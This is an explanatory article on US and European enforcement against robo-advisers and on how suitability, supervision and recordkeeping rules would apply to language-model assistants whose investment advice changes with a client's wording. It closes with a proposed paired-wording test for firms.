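Every case relies on section 206 of the Advisers Act, the antifraud section. Section 206(2), which requires only negligence, forbids any practice that "operates as a fraud or deceit" on a client. Section 206(4) is the basis for more specific rules, including an advertising rule and the compliance rule, which requires written policies reasonably designed to prevent violations. The SEC usually charged violations of several of these provisions together.

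### False statements about what the software did

Wealthfront sold a tax-loss harvesting service. Suppose Maya's fund has fallen $1,000 below what she paid for it. The software sells the fund, which gives her a $1,000 loss to set against taxable gains, and buys a similar one to keep her portfolio much the same. If she buys the original fund again within 30 days, the tax authority treats the trade as a *wash sale* and she can't use the loss that year.

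Wealthfront told clients that it "monitors all the accounts it manages for each client" to avoid wash sales. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Wealthfront Advisers, LLC* (2018), its software did no such monitoring from October 2012 until mid-May 2016. Wash sales could happen when the program rebalanced a portfolio or when clients directed trades themselves. At least 31 per cent of the accounts in the service had some, but between 2014 and 2016 they made up only about 2.3 per cent of the losses harvested, so the cost to a typical client was probably small. Wealthfront's error was promising monitoring that it did not do, and it had no written procedure for checking that the program did what clients had been told.

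The same order covers Wealthfront's advertising. The firm republished praise on Twitter from employees, investors and clients who stood to gain from new sign-ups, and did not disclose their interest. It also paid bloggers about $97,000 for referrals without the required paperwork, although it had stated in a regulatory filing that it would follow the rule on such payments.

On the same day, the SEC (2018) announced its case against Hedgeable, a much smaller firm with about $81 million under management. Hedgeable had publicly compared its clients' returns with those of two competitors. It based its own figure on less than 4 per cent of its accounts, which had done better than average, and did not base the competitors' figures on their actual trading models. A third firm, Emperor Investments, paid $25,000 in 2021 over misleading performance claims and undisclosed payments to bloggers, according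 to InvestmentNews' *SEC fines robo-adviser Emperor Investments for false disclosures* (2021).

Regulators next penalised false claims about AI. Delphia, based in Toronto, told investors that it fed its clients' data into machine learning that could predict which companies were "about to make it big". The SEC (2024) found that it had no such capability. PLANADVISER adds that Delphia began collecting the data in 2019 but never applied AI to it, and did not adequately correct its disclosures until 2023, two years after SEC examiners raised the problem.

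Global Predictions called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor". Financial Planning's *Beware, boasters* reports that the firm's chatbot only passed on recommendations that a robo-adviser had produced with conventional algorithms. According to Davis Polk (2024), the firm claimed to have more than $6 billion in assets on its platform, although it had reported to the SEC that it managed none. It also advertised a tax-loss harvesting service that did not exist. The SEC objected to how the firm described itself, and nothing in the agency's announcement suggests that conventional algorithms were a worse way to choose a portfolio.

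Regulators have also penalised firms that are not automated over their advertising. Sidley (2025) describes an adviser that paid $175,000 in December 2024 after publishing hypothetical performance on its website without the required policies. The adviser also lacked records showing how it had calculated the performance figures in its advertisements.

### Conflicts of interest inside the portfolio

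A robo-adviser applies one set of rules to every client, so a conflict of interest in those rules affects thousands of accounts at once. On 12 April 2019, SoFi Wealth sold funds run by other companies in about 20,000 client accounts and put the proceeds into two new funds sponsored by its parent company. The SEC (2021) found that the firm had not told clients that it preferred its parent's funds, or that it was using their money to help market the SoFi brand and to give the new funds a large investment on their second day of trading.

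The sales also triggered tax consequences for many clients, which SoFi Wealth had not considered. Of the findings in these cases, this is the closest to a criticism of the quality of the advice itself. InvestmentNews' *SoFi refunds investors for tax hit caused by proprietary ETFs* (2019) reports that SoFi had defended the switch as a regular change connected with clients' objectives and risk tolerance, and that it was refunding the capital gains tax by September 2019.

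Schwab's case was far larger. Its robo-adviser, Schwab Intelligent Portfolios, charged no advisory fee. Schwab told clients that a "disciplined portfolio construction methodology" determined how much cash each portfolio held. But according to the SEC's *Schwab Subsidiaries Misled Robo-Adviser Clients about Absence of Hidden Fees* (2022), Schwab moved the cash to its own bank, lent it out, and kept the difference between what borrowers paid and what clients received. Its internal data showed that under most market conditions the cash would leave clients with less money for the same risk. Manatt's *Ally Invest Settlement Signals Continued SEC Scrutiny of “No-Fee” Robo-Advisors* reports that Schwab had set the cash levels in advance to reach minimum revenue targets, and that in some conditions they could cost clients about as much as a typical advisory fee.

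Schwab paid $187 million, made up of a $135 million penalty and about $52 million in surrendered profits and interest. Schwab replied that the service recommends a portfolio based on "a client's goals, time horizon and risk profile", and that cash belongs in any sound investment strategy. The SEC objected that revenue had also influenced the portfolio and that clients didn't know this. It did not dispute that the service took account of time horizons.

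Ally Invest settled a similar case in March 2026. From September 2019 it offered "Cash-Enhanced" accounts, which had no advisory fee, and kept 30 per cent of each account in cash, partly to earn revenue for its affiliates. It did not properly disclose this for nearly six years. It also told clients that it managed their money by Modern Portfolio Theory, which seeks the mix of assets with the best expected return for a given risk, but it applied this method only to the other 70 per cent. Manatt notes that the order contains no finding of investor harm. American Banker's *Ally to pay $500,000 after SEC finds robo-advisor infractions* reports that Ally must also tell clients about the violation.

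The cost of keeping a fixed 30 per cent in cash depends heavily on the client's time horizon. If the rest of the portfolio earns 3 percentage points a year more than the cash, holding the cash lowers the overall return by about 0.9 points a year. After thirty years, Maya in version B would have nearly a quarter less than if she had been fully invested, though her portfolio would have been steadier. In version A, the cash would be the safest part of her account, and any shares in the remaining 70 per cent would put her deposit at risk. The SEC did not need to consider either client to bring its case, because the same disclosure was missing for both.

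Regulators have continued to prioritise undisclosed conflicts of interest. In September 2026 the SEC settled charges that Zoe Financial, a New York adviser, had failed to disclose such a conflict, according to Newsfile (2026).

### The withdrawn rule on predictive technology

Fuller disclosure might have protected the firm in each of these conflict cases. Under the SEC's 2023 proposal on predictive data analytics, telling clients about a conflict in the technology would not have been enough, so a firm in Schwab's position would probably have had to change how it set the cash allocation.

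Supporters of the proposal argued that few people read disclosures, and that software can exploit a conflict across many accounts faster than any human adviser. Opponents replied that the rule would cover even ordinary spreadsheets, and that disclosure and consent had long been accepted ways to handle conflicts. The SEC withdrew the proposal in 2025, along with thirteen others, and said it would issue a new one if it decided to regulate the subject. The rule would not have covered a program that ignored a client's time horizon for reasons unrelated to the firm's profits.

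Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee have asked SEC Chairman Paul Atkins to set out the agency's view of brokerage and investment advice from AI agents, according to Law360's *Dem Lawmakers Probe SEC On Brokerage AI Agents*.

### Betterment's software faults

Betterment, which also sold tax-loss harvesting, is the clearest case of a firm whose program did less than clients had signed up for. The SEC's *In the Matter of Betterment LLC* (2023) describes four problems, only two of which were coding errors.

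- *Less frequent scans.* Betterment's marketing said that it scanned accounts for losses every day. In January 2016 it split clients into two groups and began scanning each group on alternate trading days, because of limits on its trading volume. It did not study how this would affect clients or tell them about it. About 25,000 clients lost roughly $1.9 million in potential tax benefits.
- *An undisclosed restriction.* From September 2017 clients could combine a Betterment portfolio with one designed by another manager. Both might use the same funds, so selling a fund in one and buying it in the other could create a wash sale. Betterment's program avoided this by not harvesting losses in some of the overlapping asset classes. At least 3,200 accounts lost about $1 million in potential benefits.
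- *Two databases that did not match.* From April 2016 a coding error switched the service off for at least 150 accounts whose owners had switched it on.
- *Joint trust accounts.* A similar error had the same effect on more than 600 accounts between November 2015 and June 2018. Together the two errors cost clients about $1.1 million in potential benefits.

The restriction on overlapping funds was a sensible design because it prevented the trades that Wealthfront had failed to watch for. Betterment broke the rules by not telling clients what the restriction would cost them, and one of its notices suggested that harvesting would continue as before.

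Betterment learned of one coding error when a client asked about it, and of the other when an outside adviser did. The database error had lasted nearly three years, but Betterment told clients that they might have missed some opportunities in 2018, and it compensated only some of them, for that year alone. In the joint trust case, it wrongly concluded that nobody had lost anything and did not notify the other affected clients. In July 2018, it added a disclaimer to its contract saying that it did not guarantee the frequency or timing of harvests, again without notifying existing clients.

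Betterment said the problems involved less than one per cent of the losses it had harvested since the service began. The penalty was still more than twice the clients' estimated loss, and the SEC directed the money to a fund for them.

### Compliance staff who did not know what the code did

Many of Betterment's problems lasted because the people who reviewed its disclosures did not know what the engineers had changed. When Betterment halved the scanning frequency, it had no procedure for checking its public statements against software changes. In July 2017 it began requiring the chief compliance officer or a deputy to consider whether a software change called for new disclosures, but it still advertised daily scans nearly two years later.

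The SEC attributed this to the lack of a reliable channel between compliance staff and engineers. In April 2021 Betterment began requiring both groups to review product disclosures every year, and gave engineers more detailed guidance on when to consult the lawyers. Betterment also kept poor records, and for parts of the period it couldn't tell investigators which clients had turned on the tax service or which had chosen an outside manager's portfolio.

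The SEC treats this kind of weakness as a separate violation. Wealthfront, Hedgeable and SoFi Wealth breached the compliance rule, and so did Delphia, which lacked policies to ensure its advertisements were accurate, according to Crowell & Moring's *SEC Enforcement Actions Signal Enhanced Scrutiny Around “AI Washing”*.

### Why the robo-adviser cases leave suitability out

Much of the gap is probably because false statements are easier to prove than unsuitable portfolios. An investigator can prove a false statement by comparing a web page with the program behind it, and the result holds for every client who saw the page. To prove that portfolios were unsuitable, the investigator would have to examine clients' circumstances and show that each portfolio fell outside the suitable range, which competent advisers disagree about. Robo-advisers also usually ask about time horizon and apply the same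 rules to every client, so obvious mismatches between portfolio and horizon may be less common than with human advisers. But the lack of cases doesn't establish that, because many customers take complaints about unsuitable advice to private arbitration, and examiners generally don't publish their letters to individual firms.

The SEC's current approach also favours cases about disclosure. Stradley Ronon, a law firm, found that all but one of the fiduciary cases brought under Atkins up to the Ally settlement concerned the duty to disclose conflicts, rather than the broader duty, which includes care and therefore suitability. The SEC (2026) reported 348 enforcement actions for the year to September 2026 and said it was concentrating on serious violations, such as fraud and market manipulation, and on the extent of harm to investors. A case about a robo-adviser that gave slightly too little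 weight to time horizons would fit those priorities poorly, unless clients had lost a lot of money.

### Annuities that charged for an early exit

Regulators have been more willing to act on time horizons when a person sold the product. In November 2016, FINRA fined eight brokerage firms a total of $6.2 million for failing to supervise sales of variable annuities, and ordered five of them to pay customers more than $6 million.

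A variable annuity is an insurance contract whose value depends on the investment funds inside it. The insurer usually pays the broker a commission at the start and recovers it through yearly charges, so a customer who leaves early pays a surrender charge. In the common version, the B-share, surrender charges last about seven years. An L-share shortens that to three or four years but costs more every year. It suits a customer who expects to need the money fairly soon after that period ends and is willing to pay extra for the option to leave.

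FINRA was concerned about customers who bought L-shares together with long-term guarantees of minimum income or withdrawals. These customers were paying extra both for the freedom to leave early and for guarantees that are typically worth most to people who keep the contract for many years. L-shares could also pay brokers more than other versions, which gave firms another reason to check the sales carefully.

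Suppose an L-share costs Maya 0.4 percentage points a year more than a B-share. Over the thirty years of version B, the difference would take about 11 per cent of her final sum, and in return she would get only the right to leave free of charge in years four to seven. The fund inside the annuity might be suitable for retirement, but the contract would not suit her thirty-year horizon, and an adviser who looked only at how much of her money was in equities would miss this.

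FINRA mainly charged the firms with poor supervision. They had not given their brokers enough guidance on which version suited which customer, or watched properly for long-term customers who were buying the short-term version. FINRA could therefore penalise the firms without proving that each sale was unsuitable.

### Daily funds held for months

Leveraged and inverse funds, the SEC's example of a product with too short a horizon for many clients, aim to multiply or reverse an index's movement each day. Because the funds reset their positions each evening, their daily results compound over longer periods into a return quite different from a multiple of the index's.

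An index that falls 10 per cent one day, from 100 to 90, must rise 11.1 per cent the next to return to 100. Over those two days, a fund that delivers twice the index's daily return falls from 100 to 80, then rises 22.2 per cent to 97.8. A fund that delivers the opposite of the index's daily return rises from 100 to 110, then falls 11.1 per cent, also to 97.8. Both funds have lost 2.2 per cent, and after ten such pairs of days they would have lost about 20 per cent.

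Under the same assumptions about returns as in Maya's earlier examples, and leaving out fees and interest, a fund with a daily multiple m grows over T years by a factor of about

G^m × e^(−½m(m − 1)σ²T)

where G is the growth of the index (1 if it ends where it began) and σ is its volatility. The second term is the cost of daily resetting. For a fund that doubles the index (m = 2) and for one that reverses it (m = −1), it comes to e^(−σ²T). With a volatility of 16 per cent and an index that ends unchanged, the cost is about 0.01 per cent for one day, 2.5 per cent for a year and 7 per cent for three years. At 40 per cent, roughly the volatility of American shares during 2008, a single year costs 15 per cent. A steady trend in the right direction can outweigh this cost, but an inverse fund also bets against an asset that most long-term investors expect to rise.

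In May 2012 FINRA fined Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, UBS and Wells Fargo a total of more than $7.3 million over sales of leveraged and inverse exchange-traded funds, and ordered them to repay customers $1.8 million. The firms had not reasonably supervised the sales and did not understand the funds well enough to have a reasonable basis for recommending them. Some customers with conservative objectives had held the funds for extended periods.

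Wells Fargo faced the problem again in February 2020, when it agreed to pay $35 million to settle SEC charges over inverse funds. Some of its brokers and advisers had recommended that clients, including retirees with modest means and cautious or moderate risk tolerance, buy and hold the funds for months or years. The SEC charged the firm with failing to supervise these brokers and advisers and with having inadequate suitability policies. The recommendations were unsuitable for both risk tolerance and time horizon, so the case doesn't show how the SEC would treat a mismatch in time horizon alone.

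### Bonds that customers could not sell

In June 2022, the SEC filed its first lawsuit under Regulation Best Interest, against the brokerage firm Western International Securities and five of its brokers. The brokers had sold about $13.3 million of securities called L Bonds between July 2020 and April 2021, including to retirees. The case concerned customers who might need their money before the bonds matured.

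GWG Holdings issued the bonds, originally to finance buying life insurance policies from people who no longer wanted them. It kept paying the premiums and collected the payout when the insured person died, so nobody could predict when the money would arrive. The bonds lasted between two and seven years, had no public market, and gave holders only limited rights to get their money back early. GWG described them as suitable only for people with substantial financial resources and no need for liquidity.

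The SEC alleged that the brokers recommended the bonds without doing enough to understand them, and without a reasonable basis for believing the bonds were in the best interest of particular customers. Both are breaches of the care obligation. The SEC also alleged that Western breached the compliance obligation, because its policies were too general to make its brokers follow the regulation.

GWG missed payments in January 2022 and filed for bankruptcy that April. Someone who had bought a two-year bond in July 2020 to fund a purchase in July 2022 would not have had the money on time, even though the bond's term matched the goal exactly. An adviser choosing for Maya in version A therefore has to consider whether the issuer will be able to pay on time, as well as the bond's maturity date.

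GWG's bonds were already a poor match on the day of the sale for a customer who needed ready access to cash, even before the company's collapse made the harm obvious.

### What examiners found in automated advice

Regulators have raised suitability much more often in supervisory findings that carry no penalty. In May 2018 the FCA published a review of ten automated services, seven that managed portfolios online and three that gave advice. Several of the portfolio managers did not properly assess clients' knowledge and experience, objectives or capacity for loss. Some that offered a continuing service did not keep client information up to date, so a portfolio could still follow a time horizon the client had since changed. The FCA also criticised unclear fees and poor identification of vulnerable clients.

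The SEC's examiners reached similar conclusions in a November 2021 risk alert on advisers that provide electronic investment advice. Nearly all the firms they examined received a letter listing deficiencies, most often in compliance, portfolio management and marketing. Some firms based their advice on very short questionnaires, which may not have collected enough information to show that a portfolio suited the client. Some did not ask periodically whether a client's circumstances had changed. Others had never tested whether their software's advice matched clients' objectives.

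## How wording-dependent advice would be judged

A firm that tests its assistant, as the SEC's examiners want, may find that it recommends different portfolios to the same client depending on how she phrases her request. No court or regulator appears to have decided whether such advice breaks the suitability or fiduciary rules. Chen, a lawyer for investment advisers, says that even the more basic duty to verify what an AI tool writes has not come up in a live case, but expects the SEC to require it. For now, wording-dependent advice has to be judged under existing rules, which bind only certain firms and don't cover most general chatbots.

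### The argument and its premises

The case against the firm has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Two requests state the same facts about the client.
2. The assistant recommends a different portfolio in response to each.
3. The firm must base its recommendations on the client's profile.
4. Therefore something outside the profile decided at least one of the recommendations.

The hardest point to prove is often that two requests state the same facts, because rewording a request can also change its emphasis. It is easier to show that the advice differs, but the firm has to send each request several times because a model's answers also vary by chance. A difference caused by chance rather than wording doesn't excuse the firm, since neither is part of the client's profile.

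The duty to rely on the profile comes from the rules. Under Regulation Best Interest, for example, a broker needs a reasonable basis to believe that a recommendation serves the particular customer. *Agentic AI in Retail Investing* (2025), a client note from the law firm Debevoise, concludes that a broker who relied on the output of a generic prompt without considering the customer's risk tolerance, liquidity needs or objectives would probably break that rule. An investment adviser who did so would probably breach the duty of care.

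Wording-dependent advice is a less obvious failure, because the assistant may have used the client's whole profile. Suppose Maya's facts rule out anything below 50 or above 90 per cent in shares, and her phrasing moves the assistant's recommendation from 60 to 80. Both portfolios are within the range her profile allows, so the change doesn't establish that either is unsuitable. It also doesn't establish which of the two the wording affected. To show a breach, someone must also show that a portfolio fell outside her suitable range, or that the firm's way of producing advice was inadequate.

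### Three pairs of recommendations for Maya

Suppose Maya describes her horizon as "in three years" or "in 2029" in version A, and as "in 30 years" or "when I turn 64" in version B. The recommendations in the table are invented, and the suitable ranges were worked out earlier.

| Pair | Shares, first wording | Shares, second wording | Suitable range | Can she challenge the recommendation she received? |
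|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version B, both inside the range | 60% | 80% | 50–90% | No |
| Version A, one outside | 10% | 40% | 0–15% | Only if she received 40% |
| Version A, both outside | 40% | 60% | 0–15% | Yes |

In version B, Maya's phrasing moves $12,000 of her $60,000 in or out of shares. She has no good claim that her portfolio was unsuitable, since a competent adviser could have recommended either portfolio. She might argue that the firm lacked a reasonable basis, because an adviser who picks a portfolio by tossing a coin lacks one even if the result suits the client. The firm can reply that it had good reason to think anything from 50 to 90 per cent in shares would suit her, but that reply works only if somebody at the firm, or its software, had established the range. If the model landed inside the range twice by chance, the firm has a problem with its process even though Maya's portfolio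 is fine.

When one portfolio is outside the range, Maya's position depends on which wording she used. If she received 10 per cent in shares, she has nothing to complain about. With 40 per cent, the worst 1-in-100 outcome would leave her with about $53,000, which is $7,000 short of her deposit. She can challenge that recommendation without knowing that another wording would have produced a better one. The other answer still helps her as evidence, because the firm will struggle to present 40 per cent as a considered judgement if its own assistant recommended 10 per cent on the same facts.

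When both portfolios are outside the range, the difference between them hardly matters. The firm could make its assistant perfectly consistent, and the assistant could still recommend 40 per cent to every client in Maya's position.

In all three pairs, the difference between the answers is a reason to examine how the firm produces its advice. A claim about the recommendation itself depends on the range of suitable recommendations, and two differing answers can't establish that range.

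### The law allows more than one answer

A firm would most naturally argue that suitability has never required a single correct portfolio. ESMA expects a firm to identify a "range of suitable products" before considering a client's sustainability preferences. This defence defeats an individual claim in version B.

It is less effective when a regulator asks about the firm's process. Two human advisers who recommend 60 and 80 per cent can each explain the choice. One might expect lower returns from shares, and the other might put more weight on Maya's future savings. ESMA wants a firm's records to show why it gave the advice, and British firms have to explain it to the client in a suitability report. The assistant will write a plausible explanation for recommending 80 per cent, but if phrasing tipped it towards that figure, no fact about Maya explains the last 20 points, because it had the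 same facts when it recommended 60.

The firm could avoid this by deciding in advance how to choose within the range, for instance by always taking the middle. It could then record a reason for its choice, and it would give the same answer to both wordings.

### Human advisers are inconsistent too

An adviser who gives Maya an unsuitable portfolio can't defend it by pointing to the inconsistency of other advisers, and neither can a firm whose software does the same. Regulators could still reasonably consider how the assistant compares with human advisers when they decide which firms to pursue or how large a penalty to seek. Human advisers' own attitude to risk affects what they recommend, so an assistant whose advice varies less may leave clients better off. Bakshi and colleagues expressly do not claim that models advise worse than humans.

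A language model assistant can also repeat one mistake across far more clients than a human adviser can. Suppose an assistant serves 50,000 clients and recommends putting too much in shares whenever someone gives a deadline as a calendar year. If 2 per cent of clients have a short deadline and phrase it that way, 1,000 people receive the same bad advice. A hundred human advisers might make as many mistakes between them, but those mistakes would have different causes and wouldn't all lead clients to hold too much in shares.

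The firm can also find a model's fault more easily than a human adviser's. Bakshi and colleagues point out that a researcher can ask the same model about the same client again with only one answer changed. A human adviser would remember the first conversation. Because the test is easy to run, a firm that never runs it will find it harder to show that it supervised the assistant reasonably. A model's fault is also easier to fix, since one correction reaches every client.

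### Wording can carry information

The most serious objection is that the two requests don't convey the same facts. In *Information leakage from logically equivalent frames* (2006), the psychologists Shlomi Sher and Craig McKenzie argued that two logically equivalent descriptions can still tell a listener different things, because speakers don't choose their words at random. People are more likely to call a glass half empty if it used to be full, so a listener who hears the phrase has some evidence that the glass held more before. A client who mentions the chance of failure may likewise be hinting that she worries about losses.

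Prompts often contain useful information. In an August 2026 analysis, Choukhmane and colleagues compared prompts from people of similar income, wealth and age. Those that mentioned financial hardship received a recommended saving rate about 10 percentage points lower and a slightly smaller allocation to shares, which makes sense for someone who needs cash soon. In a March version of the study, they attributed much of the variation in advice to the questions people asked, and less to the models' limits. A client who mentions hardship has added a fact to her profile, so two requests that differ in this way don't satisfy the argument's opening premise, and the advice should differ.

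The objection is strongest for gain and loss wording, where the facts are the same and only the emphasis changes. It is very weak for the choice between "in 30 years" and "when I turn 64", because a client's attitude to risk doesn't depend on which one she says. It is equally weak for the order in which she lists two options. An app may also suggest a question for her to tap, and the wording then reflects the designer's emphasis rather than hers.

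Even when a client's wording does hint at her risk tolerance, the assistant needs to check with her. ESMA expects firms to record how they interpreted a client's information when they set her risk profile, and an assistant that treats a gloomy phrase as low risk tolerance without saying so leaves no such record. If it asks Maya about losses instead, her answer becomes part of the profile and the firm can rely on it.

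### Can software be a fiduciary?

Legal writers have mostly asked the broader question of whether software can meet a fiduciary's standard at all. In *Are Robots Good Fiduciaries?* (2017), Megan Ji argued that robo-advisers can satisfy the duty of care, and that regulators should worry more about loyalty, because a firm can build its conflicts of interest into an algorithm. The American College's *AI Financial Advice You Can Trust* (2026) describes a newer, related paper by Azish Filabi and co-authors, who warn that existing rules may not capture how some AI systems influence investors. Wording dependence is a failure of care. It can occur without anyone at the firm profiting from it, so the firm could disclose every conflict of interest without fixing it.

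In *AI will revolutionise financial advice*, Solowey uses agency law, the body of rules about people who act on behalf of others, to describe the relationship between the client, the software provider and the AI. Agency law fits this problem quite well because its test is generally how a reasonable agent would have understood the client's instructions. A reasonable agent who knows Maya's age would take "in 30 years" and "when I turn 64" as the same instruction.

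Andrew Lo, who co-wrote *One Size Fits None*, is more doubtful. Asked whether language models have our back, he answered "no, not yet" (Woods, 2026, *AI and Financial Agents with MIT CSAIL Professor Andrew W. Lo*). He also thinks a fiduciary duty has no force unless someone is accountable for breaching it. That concern applies mainly to general chatbots, since a regulated firm has to answer for its own assistant.

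The finance professor Bruce Carlin made a more direct legal argument in May 2026, in *AI Investment Advice May Fail Investor Protection Rules*. Carlin, Israelsen and Wazzan had collected daily stock recommendations from several language models for *AI Managed Household Portfolios* (2026). The models recommended undiversified portfolios and chose companies mainly by media attention. ThinkAdvisor's *Chatbots Chase Headlines When Picking Stocks, Research Finds* (2026) adds that a version of ChatGPT held about 20 investments, with 18 to 20 per cent of the money in the chip maker Nvidia. The recommended companies appeared in nearly ten times as many news articles as the average firm.

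This evidence supports a different complaint, that Maya's portfolio would be hard to defend however she worded her request, because a fifth of her money would be in one company. ESMA requires an appropriate degree of diversification, so a regulator could object without comparing two requests. Both complaints involve advice influenced by something other than facts about Maya, either her phrasing or a company's press coverage.

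### Failure to supervise

A regulator that can't show that a recommendation was unsuitable can still ask whether the firm supervised its assistant. FINRA took this approach with variable annuities. Under FINRA's *3110. Supervision*, a brokerage firm must supervise "each associated person" through a system reasonably designed to achieve compliance with securities law and FINRA's rules, and the firm has final responsibility for that supervision.

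A firm is unlikely to succeed in arguing that the rule doesn't cover an assistant because an assistant isn't a person. The firm must supervise the employees who chose the assistant, wrote its instructions and released it to clients. FINRA's *Supervision* also explains that written procedures must cover the types of business a firm engages in as well as its people. FINRA's *GenAI*, a section of its 2026 oversight report, lists supervision among the duties that can apply when a firm uses generative AI.

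In the same section, FINRA suggests testing a model's reliability and accuracy, monitoring prompts and responses, and having people regularly check the output for errors or bias. It says only that firms "may want to consider" these steps, so omitting one isn't automatically a violation. A firm that took none of them would need another way to show that its system was reasonably designed. In December 2026, a quarter of FINRA's member firms reported using generative AI, twice the share a year earlier (Almazora, 2026, *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny*). FINRA's latest suggestions for AI agents include detailed activity logs, clear authority to shut an agent down, and no access to trading systems.

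Human review would catch some of the problem. *Artificial Intelligence and Retail Investing*, from the Ontario Securities Commission, says that Canadian rules bar firms from giving investors recommendations without human oversight, whatever technology they use. A reviewer would probably stop the assistant from putting 40 per cent of Maya's deposit into shares. In version B, the reviewer would see either 60 or 80 per cent and approve it, because each looks reasonable alone. Someone has to send the request in two different wordings to discover that the answer depends on wording.

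### Weak compliance procedures and poor testing

SEC-registered investment advisers face a similar duty under the compliance rule, Rule 206(4)-7, which also requires them to review their written policies at least once a year. Shaw (2026) writes in *5 AI-related steps to take before the SEC examiner knocks* that few firms have clear policies on human oversight of AI.

A policy that requires an adviser to check all AI output would have the same gap as human review. A better policy would specify who tests the assistant, with which requests, when to test again, and what result would make the firm withdraw it. Betterment's compliance staff missed changes that the firm's own engineers had made. A firm that rents a model has an extra difficulty, because its supplier may replace the model without anyone at the firm changing the code.

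ESMA's guidelines are the most specific. A firm that assesses suitability with automated tools should regularly monitor and test the algorithms, and should at least have:

- documents that set out each algorithm's purpose, scope and design, including its decision rules where relevant
- a written test strategy, with test cases, results and a record of how the firm fixed any defects
- procedures for managing changes and keeping records of them
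- procedures for detecting errors and dealing with them, for example by suspending advice that is likely to be unsuitable

ESMA also says that the staff who design these tools should understand the rationale, risks and rules behind them and be able to review the resulting advice. It evidently had decision trees and scoring rules in mind. A firm can document the instructions it gives a language model, but it can't write out the rule by which the model turned Maya's profile into 80 per cent, so it has to rely more on testing. The guidelines don't mention rewording, but if clients can type whatever they like, a test strategy that uses the same neat phrasing for every imaginary client leaves out something the firm knows will vary.

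### Claims that the advice is personal

Firms often advertise their advice as personal, and the antifraud rules apply to those claims too. Chen explains that the SEC's marketing rule covers websites, social media posts, podcasts and brochures.

Whether a firm's claim about its assistant is true depends on the exact wording. "Our assistant considers your goals and time horizon" would be true of the assistant that gives Maya 60 or 80 per cent in version B, but "Your portfolio depends only on your circumstances" and a promise of consistent advice would both be false. The SEC could bring a case over such false statements even if every client's portfolio was suitable, so it could act where a suitability claim would fail.

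What the firm knew matters. Debevoise recalls that the SEC charged BlueCrest Capital, an investment firm, with failing to disclose that an algorithm managed a significant part of its clients' money and was doing worse than the firm's human traders. A firm that measured large differences in advice between wordings, kept the results to itself and went on advertising consistency would risk a similar charge. A firm that avoids testing to escape this risk weakens its defence on supervision and compliance.

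### Proving a loss

To recover money, Maya would first need a legal basis for her claim, and she would usually have to show that the firm's breach caused her a loss. The US Supreme Court decided in 1979 that clients can't sue for damages under the Advisers Act's antifraud section, although they can ask a court to cancel the advisory contract. Regulation Best Interest created no new right to sue either. She would probably have to claim breach of contract or negligence, often before an arbitrator. British law lets private individuals sue a firm for losses caused by a breach of most FCA conduct rules.

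Suppose she followed the advice to put 40 per cent of her deposit into shares, and shares fell 30 per cent over the three years. With the rest earning 2.3 per cent a year, she would have about $55,300. She would have had $60,900 with 15 per cent in shares, the most her range allows, and $64,200 with none. Her loss is $5,600 or $8,900, depending on which suitable portfolio a court uses for comparison. She might propose the 10 per cent that the assistant recommended under the other wording as a convenient comparison, which would make the loss $6,700, but that recommendation has no special authority.

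If shares had risen 30 per cent, the same bad advice would have left her about $3,400 better off than the 15 per cent portfolio, and she would have no loss to recover. In version B, she can't claim the difference between the 60 and 80 per cent portfolios as the result of unsuitable advice, because both were suitable.

Regulators don't need to prove a loss, and the SEC has penalised several firms without reporting any harm to clients. The research on inconsistent advice wouldn't provide the proof of loss that a private claim needs. Bakshi and colleagues, for instance, measured what models recommended and state that they did not measure harm.

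### Which prompts a firm must keep

Nobody can investigate the effect of wording if the firm hasn't kept a record of it. American brokers must preserve communications relating to their "business as such" under SEC Rule 17a-4, and lawyers disagree about whether this includes prompts. Diamond and Sheridan's *AI Prompts and Responses* sets out both sides. A prompt may be like a search query or an instruction to a spreadsheet, which firms don't normally have to keep. But it also looks like a message, goes to an outside company and may be the best evidence of how an employee reached a decision. Neither the SEC nor FINRA has settled the question.

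That disagreement mainly concerns employees who use AI for their own work. The case for keeping a record is much stronger when Maya talks to her broker's assistant. Diamond and Sheridan note that FINRA already holds firms responsible for chatbot messages to investors and expects them to keep records of those messages. According to Covington's *FINRA Highlights Trends and Risks in Member Firms' Use of GenAI* (2025), a chatbot's output may count as correspondence or as a retail communication, and each category has its own review and retention duties.

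In *AI and Broker-Dealer Compliance*, Saurack (2026) advises brokers to treat any AI interaction tied to customer information as a record and to keep most such records for at least three years. Chen makes a similar recommendation to investment advisers for prompts and outputs that matter to a client's advice. In Europe, ESMA wants a record of the advice even when the client doesn't follow it.

A client file that only summarizes the conversation can lose the evidence that wording affected the advice. Suppose the firm stores Maya's profile as "horizon: 30 years, tolerance: moderate", along with the recommended portfolio. Both wordings in version B would produce the same profile, so a later reader would see two different portfolios and no reason for the difference. The firm needs to record her exact words, the order in which the assistant presented any options, the hidden instructions, and the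 model's version and settings. Even a complete log only lets someone repeat the request, and nobody can do that if the supplier has withdrawn the model. This is a good reason to compare the wordings before clients depend on the advice.

### A paired test

A firm could measure the problem with a fairly simple test:

1. Choose realistic client profiles, including many with short deadlines, and have a qualified adviser set a suitable range for each before seeing any of the assistant's answers.
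2. Write two requests for each profile that state the same facts and differ in one feature, such as how they express the time horizon.
3. Have people who did not write the requests check that each pair really means the same thing. For FrameBench-HPS, Zhang and colleagues had two reviewers examine all 240 scenarios, and revised any that failed.
4. Send every request several times in separate conversations, to measure how much the answer varies by chance.
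5. Calculate the average change in the recommended share holding, and count the clients who are inside their range under one wording and outside it under the other.

If aᵢ and bᵢ are the percentages recommended to client i under the two wordings, the average change for n clients is

(|a₁ − b₁| + |a₂ − b₂| + … + |aₙ − bₙ|) / n

The vertical bars mean that a rise and a fall count equally. The table shows an invented example with five clients.

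| Client | Suitable range | First wording | Second wording | Change in points | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maya, version A | 0–15% | 10% | 40% | 30 | Pushed outside |
| Maya, version B | 50–90% | 60% | 80% | 20 | Both inside |
| Client C | 30–60% | 45% | 50% | 5 | Both inside |
| Client D | 20–45% | 60% | 55% | 5 | Both outside |
| Client E | 60–95% | 70% | 70% | 0 | Both inside |

Rewording the request changed the answer by 12 points on average and moved one client in five outside her range. If repeating an identical request changed the answer by only 2 points on average, chance would explain little of this. Client D's portfolio changed by only 5 points but was unsuitable both times, so the firm should report such clients separately.

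Bakshi and colleagues suggest another measure, the average change divided by the standard deviation of the advice across clients. This ratio compares the unwanted movement with the differences that come from personalising the advice. Their study compared the advice each household got from its 2007 and 2009 risk answers. The ratio was 0.43 to 0.52, although most households had given the same answer both times. In the invented example, the first wording's recommendations have a standard deviation of about 21 points, so the ratio is 0.57, which would be alarming for a change of wording that adds no facts.

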